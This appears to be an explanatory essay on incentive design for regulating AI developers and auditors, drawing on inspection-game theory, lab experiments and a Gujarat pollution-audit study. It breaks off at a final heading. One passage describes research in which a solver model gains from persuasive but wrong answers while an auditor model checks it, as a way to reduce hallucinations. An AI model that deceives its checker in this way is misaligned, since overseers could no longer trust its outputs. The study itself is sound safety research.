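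The heavier penalty still cuts the inspector's spending from $100 million to $10 million for every 100 developers, which is the kind of saving Becker had in mind. But society can't choose to keep up inspections and get more deterrence instead, because the inspector always cuts back.

Tsebelis therefore recommended changing the police's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the value of a catch would cut violations from 20% to 10%. If nobody rewards a regulator for enforcing, a catch may be worth less than an inspection costs. In that case, the inspector never inspects and every developer is careless.

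The paradox also depends on a catch being worth the same to the inspector whatever the size of the penalty. If the inspector instead kept a quarter of every fine, a catch would be worth $25 million when the penalty is $100 million and $250 million when it is $1,000 million, so the heavier penalty would cut violations from 20% to 2%. An agency that earns prestige from record fines would respond similarly. An inspector rewarded in either way would also gain from fining careful developers, so a government might want to penalise it for false alarms.

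### Penalising inspectors for false alarms

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the game in which the inspector loses something by raising a false alarm. It applies Becker's ideas to training language models. One model, the *solver*, answers a question, and another, the *auditor*, decides whether to send the answer for a more thorough check. The solver gains from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, as a careless developer gains from skipping safety work.

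In their simplest version, the thorough check always reaches the right verdict. Every check of a correct answer counts as a false alarm and costs the auditor a further amount, *f*, on top of the cost of checking. The solver loses nothing by it. In the notation used here, the auditor is indifferent when *v* × *b* = *k* + (1 − *v*) × *f*, which gives

*v* = (*k* + *f*) / (*b* + *f*).

Without a charge for false alarms, the violation rate is *k*/*b*, as before, or 20% in the example. A charge of $5 million raises it to 33%, and one of $15 million raises it to 50%. The charge makes inspecting less attractive to the regulator, so more developers have to be careless before inspecting is worthwhile.

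These figures are too high for a regulator of companies, because most inspections of careful developers don't end in a wrongful finding of breach. If only a share *a* of those inspections do, the charge applies only to that share, and *f* becomes *a* × *f* in the formula. If *a* is 10% and the charge is $15 million, violations rise from 20% to about 25%. The government could bring them back to 20% by making each catch worth $31 million to the inspector instead of $25 million.

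Charging inspectors for false alarms might still be worthwhile, because it gives them a reason to check their evidence before accusing anyone, and fewer false alarms mean smaller losses for careful developers. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats *a* as fixed. But a government that punishes inspectors' mistakes without also rewarding their successes should expect fewer inspections for any given level of carelessness.

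Agarwal and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write code while an auditor checked it. They point out that the two models generally don't settle into the game's equilibrium, so they used a program that kept adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced *hallucinations*, meaning confident wrong answers, by as much as 52% on programming tests. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, it reduced them by 32% compared with a system with fixed rewards.

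These results concern language models in training, not the companies that build them. The researchers use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. They can also change the rewards after every round, whereas a legislature may take years to change a penalty, and developers and regulators can anticipate the change. Only the formula applies to companies, and only if regulators weigh costs and rewards as it assumes.

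### Fixing the inspection rate in advance

The paradox disappears if the inspector has to inspect at a fixed rate whatever it expects to find. The developer then faces a known *q*, and Becker's condition for care applies again. With inspections that never err, it is

*q* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose the law requires inspections of 10% of developers, chosen at random. With a penalty of $100 million, a developer expects to pay $10 million and save $20 million by being careless, so every developer is careless. With a penalty of $1,000 million, it expects to pay $100 million, so every developer is careful. With the inspection rate fixed, the heavier penalty has its full effect. The earlier results about the smallest sufficient penalty therefore all assume a fixed rate.

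Committing an inspector to a fixed inspection rate requires few extra inspections. With a penalty of $1,000 million, an inspector that is free to choose its rate inspects 2% of developers, and 20% of developers are careless. Suppose the law instead obliges it to inspect 2.5%, which is 25 out of every 1,000 developers rather than 20. The expected penalty for a careless developer is then $25 million, which is more than it saves by being careless, so no developer is careless.

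A commitment to inspect is hard to keep. The inspector spends money on inspections and never catches anyone, so it would save money by quietly stopping. Once developers suspected this, some would become careless again. The inspector therefore needs a legal duty or some other outside pressure to keep inspecting an industry that looks well behaved.

Who chooses the fixed rate also matters. In the example, an inspector that cares only about the value of its catches would announce a rate just below 2%. Every developer would then be careless, and each inspection would produce a catch worth $20 million after costs. In *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, Andreozzi (2004) derived a similar result about rewards from the inspection game. A legislature that wants fewer violations should therefore set the rate itself, or judge the inspector by how many developers comply.

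Lin and colleagues, whose work on deleting personal data from AI models was discussed earlier, compare the two arrangements. In one, the auditor keeps its inspection plans secret, and it and the company choose at the same time. In the other, the auditor announces how intensively it will inspect, and the company responds. They prove that announced inspections are more cost-effective, because the announcement works as a commitment. In their simulations, which use real data, the auditor and the company both did better when inspections were announced.

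Lin and colleagues also find that a regulator's effort can fall for reasons unrelated to the penalty. As more users ask for their data to be deleted, the company loses more accuracy by complying, so it deletes less thoroughly. This makes the breach easier to detect, and the regulator may do best by inspecting less. They think this is consistent with recent reductions in auditing in China despite growing numbers of requests, though other explanations are possible.

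### Repeated encounters

A regulator usually deals with the same few AI developers for years. According to Rauhut and Junker, the political scientist William Bianco and colleagues objected to Tsebelis's model in 1990 on the grounds that the two sides might reach an understanding. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2015), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues work out what such an understanding could achieve between an employer and an employee.

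In this game, the employee loses 15 points by working, and the employer loses 15 by inspecting. The employee receives a wage of 20 points from the employer unless an inspection reveals shirking. If they play only once, the equilibrium rates of inspection and shirking are both 75%. Their combined earnings would be highest if the employee always worked and the employer never inspected.

Even in a repeated game, the employer can't get the employee to work all the time without inspections. An employee who always works earns no more on average than in the one-off equilibrium, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium doesn't outweigh the immediate gain from shirking. But the employer can tolerate shirking every tenth round, for example, and threaten to go back to frequent inspections if the employee shirks at any other time. This deters extra shirking because the employee would lose the tolerated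 rounds. The more likely the relationship is to continue, the less shirking the employer has to tolerate, until the employee works almost all the time without inspections.

This may describe how some regulators deal with firms they know well, but it depends on the employer finding out after every round whether the employee worked. If an AI regulator doesn't inspect, it often can't tell whether the developer has broken the understanding. Repetition will probably help most with breaches the regulator can see without inspecting, such as a missed reporting deadline.

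### What people do in experiments

The equilibrium also requires a good deal of strategic thinking, because each side has to choose its own rate according to the other side's payoffs. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and Rauhut's article with Junker report on experiments that tested whether people do this, with 196 participants.

Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors, and assigned each inspector to one potential thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty rose from 6 points to 25 halfway through the first experiment, and fell from 25 to 6 halfway through the second.

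In equilibrium, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round rates that Rauhut and Junker observed.

| Penalty and experiment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
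| 6 points, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than the theory requires, so theft also fell. With the light penalty and an inspection rate of 56%, a thief could expect to lose about 3.4 points and gain 5. With the heavy penalty and an inspection rate of 31%, the expected loss was almost 8 points.

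Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who decided partly by calculation and partly at random, and the results matched the experiment best when chance accounted for about half of each decision. When simulated players made no random errors, theft and inspection both swung widely but averaged out at the predicted rates. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the simulations depend on the kind of randomness they assumed.

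It is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in inspection games, and these participants had 15 rounds at each penalty. A company whose lawyers study the regulator for years might come closer to the equilibrium, and so might an agency that reviews its caseload every year, but large organisations can also be slow to change their habits.

The employment experiment found a similar gap between theory and behaviour. When employers could only inspect and withhold the wage, they inspected 70% of the time, close to the predicted 75%, but employees shirked only 46% of the time. Nosenzo and colleagues then let some employers punish employees further after an inspection. Each point the employer spent cost the employee three, up to a maximum of 15. In a one-off game, a selfish employer should never pay to punish, so the option should have no effect, but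 shirking fell to 29%. When punishment cost the employer as much as the employee, the results didn't differ significantly from the original game.

Rewarding good work after an inspection also cut shirking to 29%. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15%. Allowing punishment without inspection did not make punishment more effective. But here too, employers always learned who had worked, whereas an AI regulator often would not learn which developers had been careful.

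*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier experiment by the same team, compared fixed fines with fixed bonuses. The standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance increase them. The second prediction makes sense if the inspector pays the bonus, because the bonus then discourages inspections, as a charge for false alarms does. In the laboratory, fines reduced violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than the theory predicted.

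In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) tested Tsebelis's own remedy, larger rewards for inspectors, on 200 people, again divided into potential thieves and inspectors. The larger rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also led to more inspections, which it doesn't predict.

The strongest evidence against the paradox comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of catching a thief, from 25% to 85%, at a cost that rose from 75 to 750 points. Depending on the version, the enforcer, the third member or the computer set the sanction.

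Enforcers chose a higher chance of detection for heavier sanctions when a person had set the sanction, which is the opposite of what Tsebelis would expect. When a computer had drawn the sanction at random, its size made no difference to the chance they chose. Enforcers were protecting a charity, and each group played only once, so nobody could learn over several rounds that inspections were no longer worthwhile. The result may therefore apply better to a new and motivated agency than to one whose inspections have found nothing for ten years.

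Potential thieves in the experiment knew the sanction but not the chance of detection, and they didn't expect heavier sanctions to come with more detection. A legislature that raises a fine therefore can't count on developers to expect more inspections unless it announces them.

The theory also depends on its assumptions about payoffs. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from empirical studies and concluded that severity may affect offending after all. Together, the experiments suggest that a heavier penalty usually deters some violations even when inspectors can respond. They also give a government reason to check whether inspections decline after it raises a penalty.

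### Rules, budgets and discretion

For AI developers, much depends on whether the law fixes the number of inspections or leaves it to an agency. Illinois has chosen fixed yearly audits, so nobody has to decide whether to inspect. The European AI Office can use its powers when it sees fit. An agency with this freedom can concentrate on developers that look suspicious and respond to events such as the Hugging Face attack. But if several years pass without a serious finding, it may move its staff to other work.

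An agency's budget can strengthen or weaken its commitment to inspect. If a government pays for a team that can do nothing but inspect AI developers, one more inspection takes very little away from the agency's other work, so *k* is low, and in the game a low *k* means few violations. If the same staff also handle consumer complaints, each inspection leaves some complaints unanswered. A government may also decide from a short list of cases that it can cut the agency's funding, which lowers the inspection rate even if the agency would have kept it up.

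A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum number of random inspections and letting the agency add more. A heavier penalty would lower the minimum needed, but in an industry this small the minimum could become too low to be credible. With ten developers, an inspection rate of 2% a year means one inspection every five years, so outsiders would take a long time to notice if the agency had stopped inspecting.

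A law can also set the number of audits more easily than their quality. Suppose every developer has a yearly audit, but the auditor can choose between a thorough check and a superficial one that finds nothing. If the thorough check costs *k* more and catching a careless developer is worth *b* to the auditor, the auditor faces the same choice as the inspector in the original game. Only a fraction *c*/*F* of audits will be thorough, and a heavier penalty will lower that fraction without changing the number of audits.

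## When users cannot tell diligent regulators from lax ones

When users can't tell diligent regulators from lax ones, they can't punish superficial audits by refusing AI systems whose regulators they distrust. They can only decide whether to trust AI systems in general, so a regulator gains nothing by being diligent. Alalawi and colleagues analyse the consequences.

### Three groups that copy success

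In each encounter in the model, one user, one developer and one regulator meet at random. The user either adopts the developer's system or refuses it, and the developer is either careful or careless. The regulator either *enforces*, checking the developer and punishing carelessness, or is *lax* and does neither.

A safe system is worth *U* to a user who adopts it, and an unsafe one is worth μ × *U*. An unsafe system is still better than none if μ is between 0 and 1, but it harms the user if μ is negative. When the user adopts a system, the developer makes a gross profit of *P* and the regulator receives funding of *g*, for example through a tax on sales. As before, care costs the developer *c*, the penalty is *F*, enforcement costs the regulator *k*, and catching a careless developer is worth *b* to the regulator. In the basic version *b* is negative, because imposing a penalty takes work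 and earns no reward. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Enforces | *U* | *P* − *c* | *g* − *k* |
| Careful | Lax | *U* | *P* − *c* | *g* |
| Careless | Enforces | μ × *U* | *P* − *F* | *g* − *k* + *b* |
| Careless | Lax | μ × *U* | *P* | *g* |

If the user refuses, a careful developer has still spent *c* and an enforcing regulator has still spent *k*. Everyone else gets zero.

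People in the model don't work out the best choice, but compare their results with those of someone else in their own group and tend to copy whoever is doing better. This tendency is weak in the simulations. A developer that earns 3.5 copies one that earns 4 about 51% of the time, and the one that earns 4 copies the other about 49% of the time. Over many comparisons, the choice that earns more still tends to spread, and it spreads faster when its advantage is larger.

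### Why a heavier penalty fails

Let *x* be the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of developers that are careful, and *z* the share of regulators that enforce. Averaging over all encounters, care improves a developer's payoff by

*x* × *z* × *F* − *c*,

and enforcing improves a regulator's payoff by

*x* × (1 − *y*) × *b* − *k*.

The first expression is Becker's condition again, with *x* × *z* as the chance of paying the penalty. *F* appears only in this expression, where it is multiplied by the share of regulators that enforce.

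The second expression is always negative in the basic version, because *k* is a cost and *b* is negative. Lax regulators therefore do better than enforcing ones whatever everyone else does, and the enforcing ones copy them. Even if 99% of regulators enforce at the start, that share falls towards zero. The expected penalty falls with it, however large *F* is, and developers stop taking care.

This failure arises because a lax regulator receives the same funding, *g*, as an enforcing one, so a regulator gains nothing from catching a careless developer. In the inspection game described earlier, the inspector did gain something from a catch, so it never stopped inspecting altogether. Inaccurate tests play no part in the failure, since an enforcing regulator in the model catches every careless developer it meets and never accuses a careful one (*d* is 100% and *a* is zero).

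### Why users refuse safe systems

A user who adopts a system gains *U* × [*y* + μ × (1 − *y*)] on average. If μ is positive, users gain from adopting even when every developer is careless, so the market ends up with everybody using unsafe systems and nobody enforcing the rules. Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that systems are safe.

If μ is negative, users benefit on average from adopting AI only when the share of careful developers exceeds −μ / (1 − μ). This threshold is 9% if an unsafe system does a tenth as much harm as a safe one does good, 50% if harm and benefit are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

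Suppose harm and benefit are equal and 40 out of 100 developers are careful. A user who adopts a system at random loses 0.2 × *U* on average, so users sensibly refuse all 100 systems, including the 40 safe ones. The careful developers then lose their customers as well as the money they spent on care, which gives them another reason to stop taking care. In the end no user adopts, no developer takes care and no regulator enforces. No one can gain by acting differently alone, because a careful developer would have no customers and an enforcing regulator would have no funding.

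In the model, enforcement doesn't directly protect users who have adopted an unsafe system, because they still suffer the harm even if the developer is penalized. Real regulators can also publish their findings, which users could consult before adopting a system. But users then need to know how much work the regulator put into those findings.

Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an unsafe system does twice as much harm as a safe one does good. Adoption is then worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the systems on offer are safe. A diligent regulator examines every developer, catching 80% of careless ones (*d*) and wrongly flagging 10% of careful ones (*a*). Of the developers it clears, 82% are careful, so users should adopt their systems. A lax regulator clears everybody, so only 50% of the developers it clears are careful. A user who thinks the regulator is equally likely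 to be diligent or lax should expect about 61% of cleared developers to be careful, and should therefore refuse to adopt their systems, even if the regulator is in fact diligent.

### How much time a heavier penalty buys

A larger penalty does delay the point at which care stops paying. Suppose that nearly all users adopt, nearly all developers are careful, and half of the regulators enforce. The ratio of enforcing to lax regulators then shrinks at a rate of *k*, and care stops paying once *z* falls below *c*/*F*. This happens at time

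*t* = ln(*F*/*c* − 1) / *k*.

The table uses a cost of care of 0.5, as Alalawi and colleagues do. The time units are arbitrary and can't be converted into years.

| Penalty (*F*) | Cost of enforcing (*k*) | Share of regulators enforcing when care stops paying | Time until care stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 33% | 13.9 |

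Making the penalty a hundred times heavier lengthens the time about eightfold, because each further tenfold increase adds only about 4.6 units. Making enforcement ten times cheaper lengthens the time more.

Careless developers need time to spread after that moment. With the smaller penalty, their share returns to its starting level after about 2.9 units. With the penalty of 150, it returns after about 416 units in the equations, because the penalty first reduces careless developers to a fraction far smaller than one firm in any real industry, and their share has to grow back from there. The delay is this long because the equations treat the industry as infinitely large. In an industry of 100 developers, where one occasionally tries something new instead of copying others, the first to skip its safety work after 11.4 units would profit, and others would start to copy it.

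### Rewarding regulators for catches

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators for catching careless developers, which makes *b* positive. If all users adopt, regulators then gain by enforcing whenever the share of careless developers exceeds *k*/*b*. In one set of simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set *b* at 1.5, *k* and *c* at 0.5, and *F* at 1.5. With these values, regulators gain by enforcing when more than a third of developers are careless, and developers gain by taking care when more than a third of regulators enforce.

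The result can be a cycle, in which regulators stop enforcing once few developers are careless and start again when more become careless. Over a full cycle, the average share of careless developers is *k*/*b* and the average share of enforcing regulators is *c*/*F*, as in the inspection game. A heavier penalty therefore again reduces the average share of regulators who enforce, without changing the average share of developers who are careless.

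If a third of developers are careless on average, users who have already adopted AI have reason to keep using it as long as an unsafe system does less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. But if unsafe systems do any harm at all, the market can also collapse completely and permanently, as it did in several of the paper's simulations. In another set of simulations, with 100 members in each group and random events included, rewards led to a mixture of safe and unsafe systems when unsafe ones were still useful to users. When unsafe systems were harmful, users never came to trust AI, whatever the reward.

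For harmful systems, the preprint also wrongly lists a second state as stable when the penalty exceeds the cost of care. In this state, all users adopt and all developers are careful, although no regulator enforces. A state's stability depends on its *eigenvalues*, which here are the rates at which a few people who choose differently would multiply or die out. If an eigenvalue is positive, they multiply and the state is unstable. When no regulator enforces, a developer that skips its safety work saves the cost of care, *c*, and risks no penalty, so careless developers multiply at a rate of *c*. The preprint's formula for this eigenvalue, *c* − *F* × *z*, also gives *c* when *z* is zero.

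A market could stay near this state for a while, because careless developers would start from a tiny share. In one of the simulations, regulators stop enforcing once all developers are careful. But the only stable state in which everyone in each group behaves alike is the one where no users adopt AI, no developers are careful and no regulators enforce. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusions of the preprint, which Alalawi and colleagues posted in March 2024. In the abstract of the journal version, published online in July 2025, they repeat these conclusions and claim only that rewards bring "some level of safe development" if the technology is not too risky.

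Rewarding regulators for catching careless developers can't produce a market in which every developer is careful, because regulators earn the rewards only when some developers are careless. Other ways of paying private auditors may avoid this problem.

### Users who judge the regulator

The other remedy relies on users who adopt a system only if its regulator has a good reputation. In this version of the model, reputations are public and always accurate, so a lax regulator has no users and receives no funding. Enforcing now improves a regulator's payoff by

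*x* × *g* + *x* × (1 − *y*) × *b* − *k*,

where *x* is the share of users who trust in this conditional way. Because *g* appears in the expression, a regulator can gain by enforcing even when there is nobody to catch.

The preprint omits the stability analysis for this version on the grounds that it resembles the one for rewards, but the result is quite different. Suppose all users trust conditionally, all developers are careful and all regulators enforce. A regulator that stops enforcing saves *k* but loses *g*. A developer that skips its safety work saves *c* but pays *F*. A user who refuses loses *U*. The state is therefore stable if

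*g* > *k* and *F* > *c*.

With the paper's usual values, funding of 4 far exceeds an enforcement cost of 0.5, and a penalty of 1.5 exceeds a cost of care of 0.5. A penalty of 0.6 would be enough to keep the state stable. A larger penalty makes the state easier to reach, because developers then do better by taking care even when fewer regulators enforce.

Conditional trust can also help a market recover from collapse. When every regulator is lax, conditional users refuse every system, as do users who never adopt. Both groups get nothing, so the share of conditional users can rise by chance. Once that share passes *k* / (*g* + *b*), or about 14% with the usual values and no reward for catches, a regulator that starts to enforce earns more than it spends. Developers have a reason to take care once *x* × *z* exceeds one third. The recovery fails if too many users are harmed and give up before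 then. In the simulations with cheap enforcement, conditional trust worked at every level of reward, whether or not unsafe systems were harmful.

Conditional trust didn't work when enforcement was expensive. With the cost of enforcement, *k*, at 5 and funding still at 4, an enforcing regulator lost money even when every user trusted it. Careful development and enforcement then appeared only in cycles, and only if the reward for catches was high enough and unsafe systems were not harmful. Adoption was also lower than without conditional trust, because users refused unsafe systems that would still have been useful to them.

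Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large models and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective. In the model, both measures would help by lowering the regulator's enforcement costs.

### What a reputation has to show

Real reputations are less accurate than the model assumes. Suppose users trust an enforcing regulator with probability *h* and mistake a lax one for a diligent one with probability *m*. When all developers are careful, the regulator gains by enforcing only if

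(*h* − *m*) × *g* > *k*.

This has the same form as the condition for developers, with *h* − *m* in place of *d* − *a*. If funding is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, users have to trust diligent regulators at least 12.5 percentage points more often than lax ones. If they trust both equally, no amount of funding gives a regulator a reason to enforce, just as no penalty gives developers a reason to take care when regulators can't tell them apart. The penalty also has to exceed *c*/*h*, because in the model a developer pays it only when somebody adopts its system.

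The number of violations a regulator finds is a poor basis for its reputation, because a low number can mean either that the regulator is lax or that developers are careful. Users need evidence of how the regulator checks developers. Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering AI models, so that users can see which evaluations apply to which system, and having regulators publish their planned tests in advance. Both would make it harder to pass off a superficial check as a thorough one. But a regulator could carry out every test it had announced and still be unable to tell careful developers from careless ones.

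Few individuals will look up any of this. The paper particularly emphasizes large companies that use an AI system to build services for many people. Such a company can afford to investigate a regulator, and its decision can affect thousands of users at once.

The remedy also depends on how regulators are funded. In the model, a regulator that loses users' trust loses its funding. A public agency that receives the same budget whether or not people use AI has no such incentive, so its government, rather than users, would have to judge its work. The model's μ also measures only the harm to the person who adopts the system. The July 2026 attack harmed Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use the system responsible. Users may keep adopting a system that is useful to them but dangerous to others, even if they have good information about its regulator.

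### When the penalty is certain

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues make the penalty automatic whenever someone uses a careless developer's system. In the three-group model, this is like fixing *z* at 100%, which turns the developer's condition into *x* × *F* > *c*. When everybody adopts, any penalty above the cost of care is enough to satisfy it. The two papers reach different conclusions about penalties because *Trust or Check?* assumes enforcement, which the earlier paper has to explain.

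In the later paper, each user deals with the same developer for several rounds, ten in the examples, and can pay to check whether it was careful. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt without checking, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop using a system when they find carelessness. Two more kinds start the same way. One relaxes after three careful rounds in a row and then checks only a quarter of the time. The other gives up on a developer after three careless rounds in a row, but still checks a quarter of the time in case the developer has improved.

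Three outcomes in which everybody in each group behaves alike can be stable:

| Outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that nobody adopts | Unsafe systems harm users |
| Unsafe systems that everybody adopts | Unsafe systems are still useful, and the penalty is below the cost of care |
| Safe systems that everybody adopts | The penalty exceeds the cost of care |

If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty exceeds the cost of care, the first and third outcomes are both stable. Developers would stay careful if all users adopted their systems, but users might never start adopting them. Such a penalty is therefore not always enough to create trust, even when enforcement is certain.

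### What checking by users adds

Most of the paper's results on checking come from a setting in which the penalty is far too small to make care worthwhile by itself. The penalty is 0.1, the cost of care is 0.5, and a safe system is worth 4 a round each to the developer and the user. With a user who always adopts, a careless developer earns 3.9 a round and a careful one earns 3.5. With a user who checks every round, a careless developer makes a sale only in the first of the ten rounds and averages 0.39, while a careful one still earns 3.5. Losing customers therefore hurts a careless developer much more than the formal penalty does. If the rest of the users always adopt, a developer earns more by being careful once about 11% of users check.

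All users benefit from checks, but only those who check bear the cost. Once developers are careful, a user who stops checking saves money and loses nothing, so others do the same until developers can gain from carelessness again. Lax regulators spread for the same reason. In simulations of very large populations, developers became fully careful when checks cost little. At a cost of 0.5, care and checking rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers took advantage of this, and users then abandoned the systems.

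Users who relax after three careful rounds make checking more sustainable because they spend less than half as much on checking as users who check every time. In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, users who relax or give up became the most common kinds when a check cost up to about 0.2. More users adopted AI when these strategies were available, at every cost of checking that Bashir and colleagues tried.

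In other simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error from their own results instead of copying others, and cooperation survived at higher checking costs. At a cost of 1, enough users kept checking occasionally to keep most developers careful. At a cost of 2, which is half the value of a safe system, users stopped checking, developers became careless and users left. But when everybody experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still careful at that cost. When people learned faster and experimented less, careful developers disappeared at a cost of only 1. The cost at which checking breaks down depends heavily on how people learn, and the paper has no data on how real users learn.

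In the model, a check always reveals whether the developer was careful. Real users mostly see only what a system produces, and a careless developer's system may work well for months. Suppose a check exposes carelessness only one time in ten. A user who checks every round would then stay with a careless developer for about 6.5 of the ten rounds on average, and about 29% of users would have to check for developers to do better by being careful. If checks revealed nothing, being careful would not be the better choice for developers even if every user checked.

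Bashir and colleagues suggest that a user might also look up how regulators audited a system. This could take much less effort than testing the system, and they recommend standardised documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations to reduce that effort. But the user then relies on the auditor and has to know whether the audit was thorough.

### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the three-group game. A program described the game and its payoffs in words to three copies of the same model, which acted as user, developer and regulator and couldn't communicate with each other. The payoffs matched those of Alalawi and colleagues. Enforcement cost either 0.5 or 5, and unsafe systems were either slightly harmful or slightly useful.

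In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt without it, and its players became more trusting and followed the rules more often with it. Mistral Large's players often chose adoption, care and enforcement without conditional trust, but with it, users refused to adopt, developers were careless and regulators were lax. Whether publishing regulators' reputations appears to help in these games therefore depends on which model is tested.

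Under conditional trust, when enforcement costs 0.5, no player can gain in a single round by changing its choice alone if everybody cooperates or if nobody does. Each player's best choice depends on what it expects of the others, and the payoffs don't determine which expectation is right. Real users, developers and regulators could face the same difficulty. If they all expected lax enforcement, a public record of diligence might take a long time to change their minds.

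The payoffs don't easily explain some of the other choices. When users didn't judge regulators, Mistral Large still favoured adoption, care and enforcement, even though the regulator would give up 5 points to check a developer that was already careful. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models mix the payoffs with what their training data contain about real companies and governments.

The two models also behaved differently when the game lasted ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while its users trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a user who dislikes risk. With conditional trust and low enforcement costs, both models mostly returned to distrustful users, careless developers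 and lax regulators in these tests. GPT-4o had cooperated in the same game without personalities, so a small change to the instructions was enough to reverse its behaviour.

These experiments are very weak evidence about real users. No people took part, and the players read a complete list of payoffs, which no real user has. Both models have since been superseded. The experiments are better evidence of what might happen if governments or companies asked language models for advice on regulation, and Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating such decisions. To find out whether people withdraw their trust from lax regulators, researchers would have to give human users imperfect information about regulators and let them decide which systems to adopt.

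## Making auditors worth believing

Most users will never investigate a developer or its regulator. At best, they will read an auditor's report. In many industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports a breach may lose a client. An auditor that passes every company keeps its clients and can skip most of the work.

Suppose an honest audit would find 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones in breach. If the auditor reports only a quarter of what it finds, these rates fall to 20% and 2.5%. Their ratio, *d*/*a*, is still 8, and a penalty four times as large would restore the incentive to take care, just as it would if inspections were a quarter as frequent. But if the auditor reports nothing, both rates are zero and no penalty has any effect, however good the tests were.

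A heavier penalty can push auditors towards reporting nothing. A developer facing a $100 million fine would gain up to $100 million from a clean report, which is many times the price of an audit. It can seek one without offering a bribe by hiring an auditor known for leniency. Careless developers gain most from doing this, so *d* will probably fall faster than *a*.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

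Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had failed. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some readings. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit, while independent engineers who repeated the measurements found 59% above it.

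The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of the 473 factories in the study, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

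The table compares auditors and engineers on the same pollutants at the same factories, near the end of the second year. The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that auditors never reported a breach that wasn't there. If they sometimes did, the true share is lower.

| System | Readings above the limit, according to engineers | Readings above the limit, according to auditors | Share of breaches that auditors reported, at most |
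|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 44% | 16% | 35% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 33% | 86% |

Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more breaches under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, and nobody had invented a better test. If false alarms were negligible, a rise in *d* from 35% to 86% would let a legislature cut the penalty by more than half without weakening deterrence.

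Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water and electricity, for factories far above the limit. More truthful reports thus made the existing penalties work better, but only for factories that polluted enough to risk them.

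The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The reforms probably also depend on each other. Auditors paid a higher fee could still take side payments if nobody re-checked their work, and re-checks would help less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

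### What could carry over to AI

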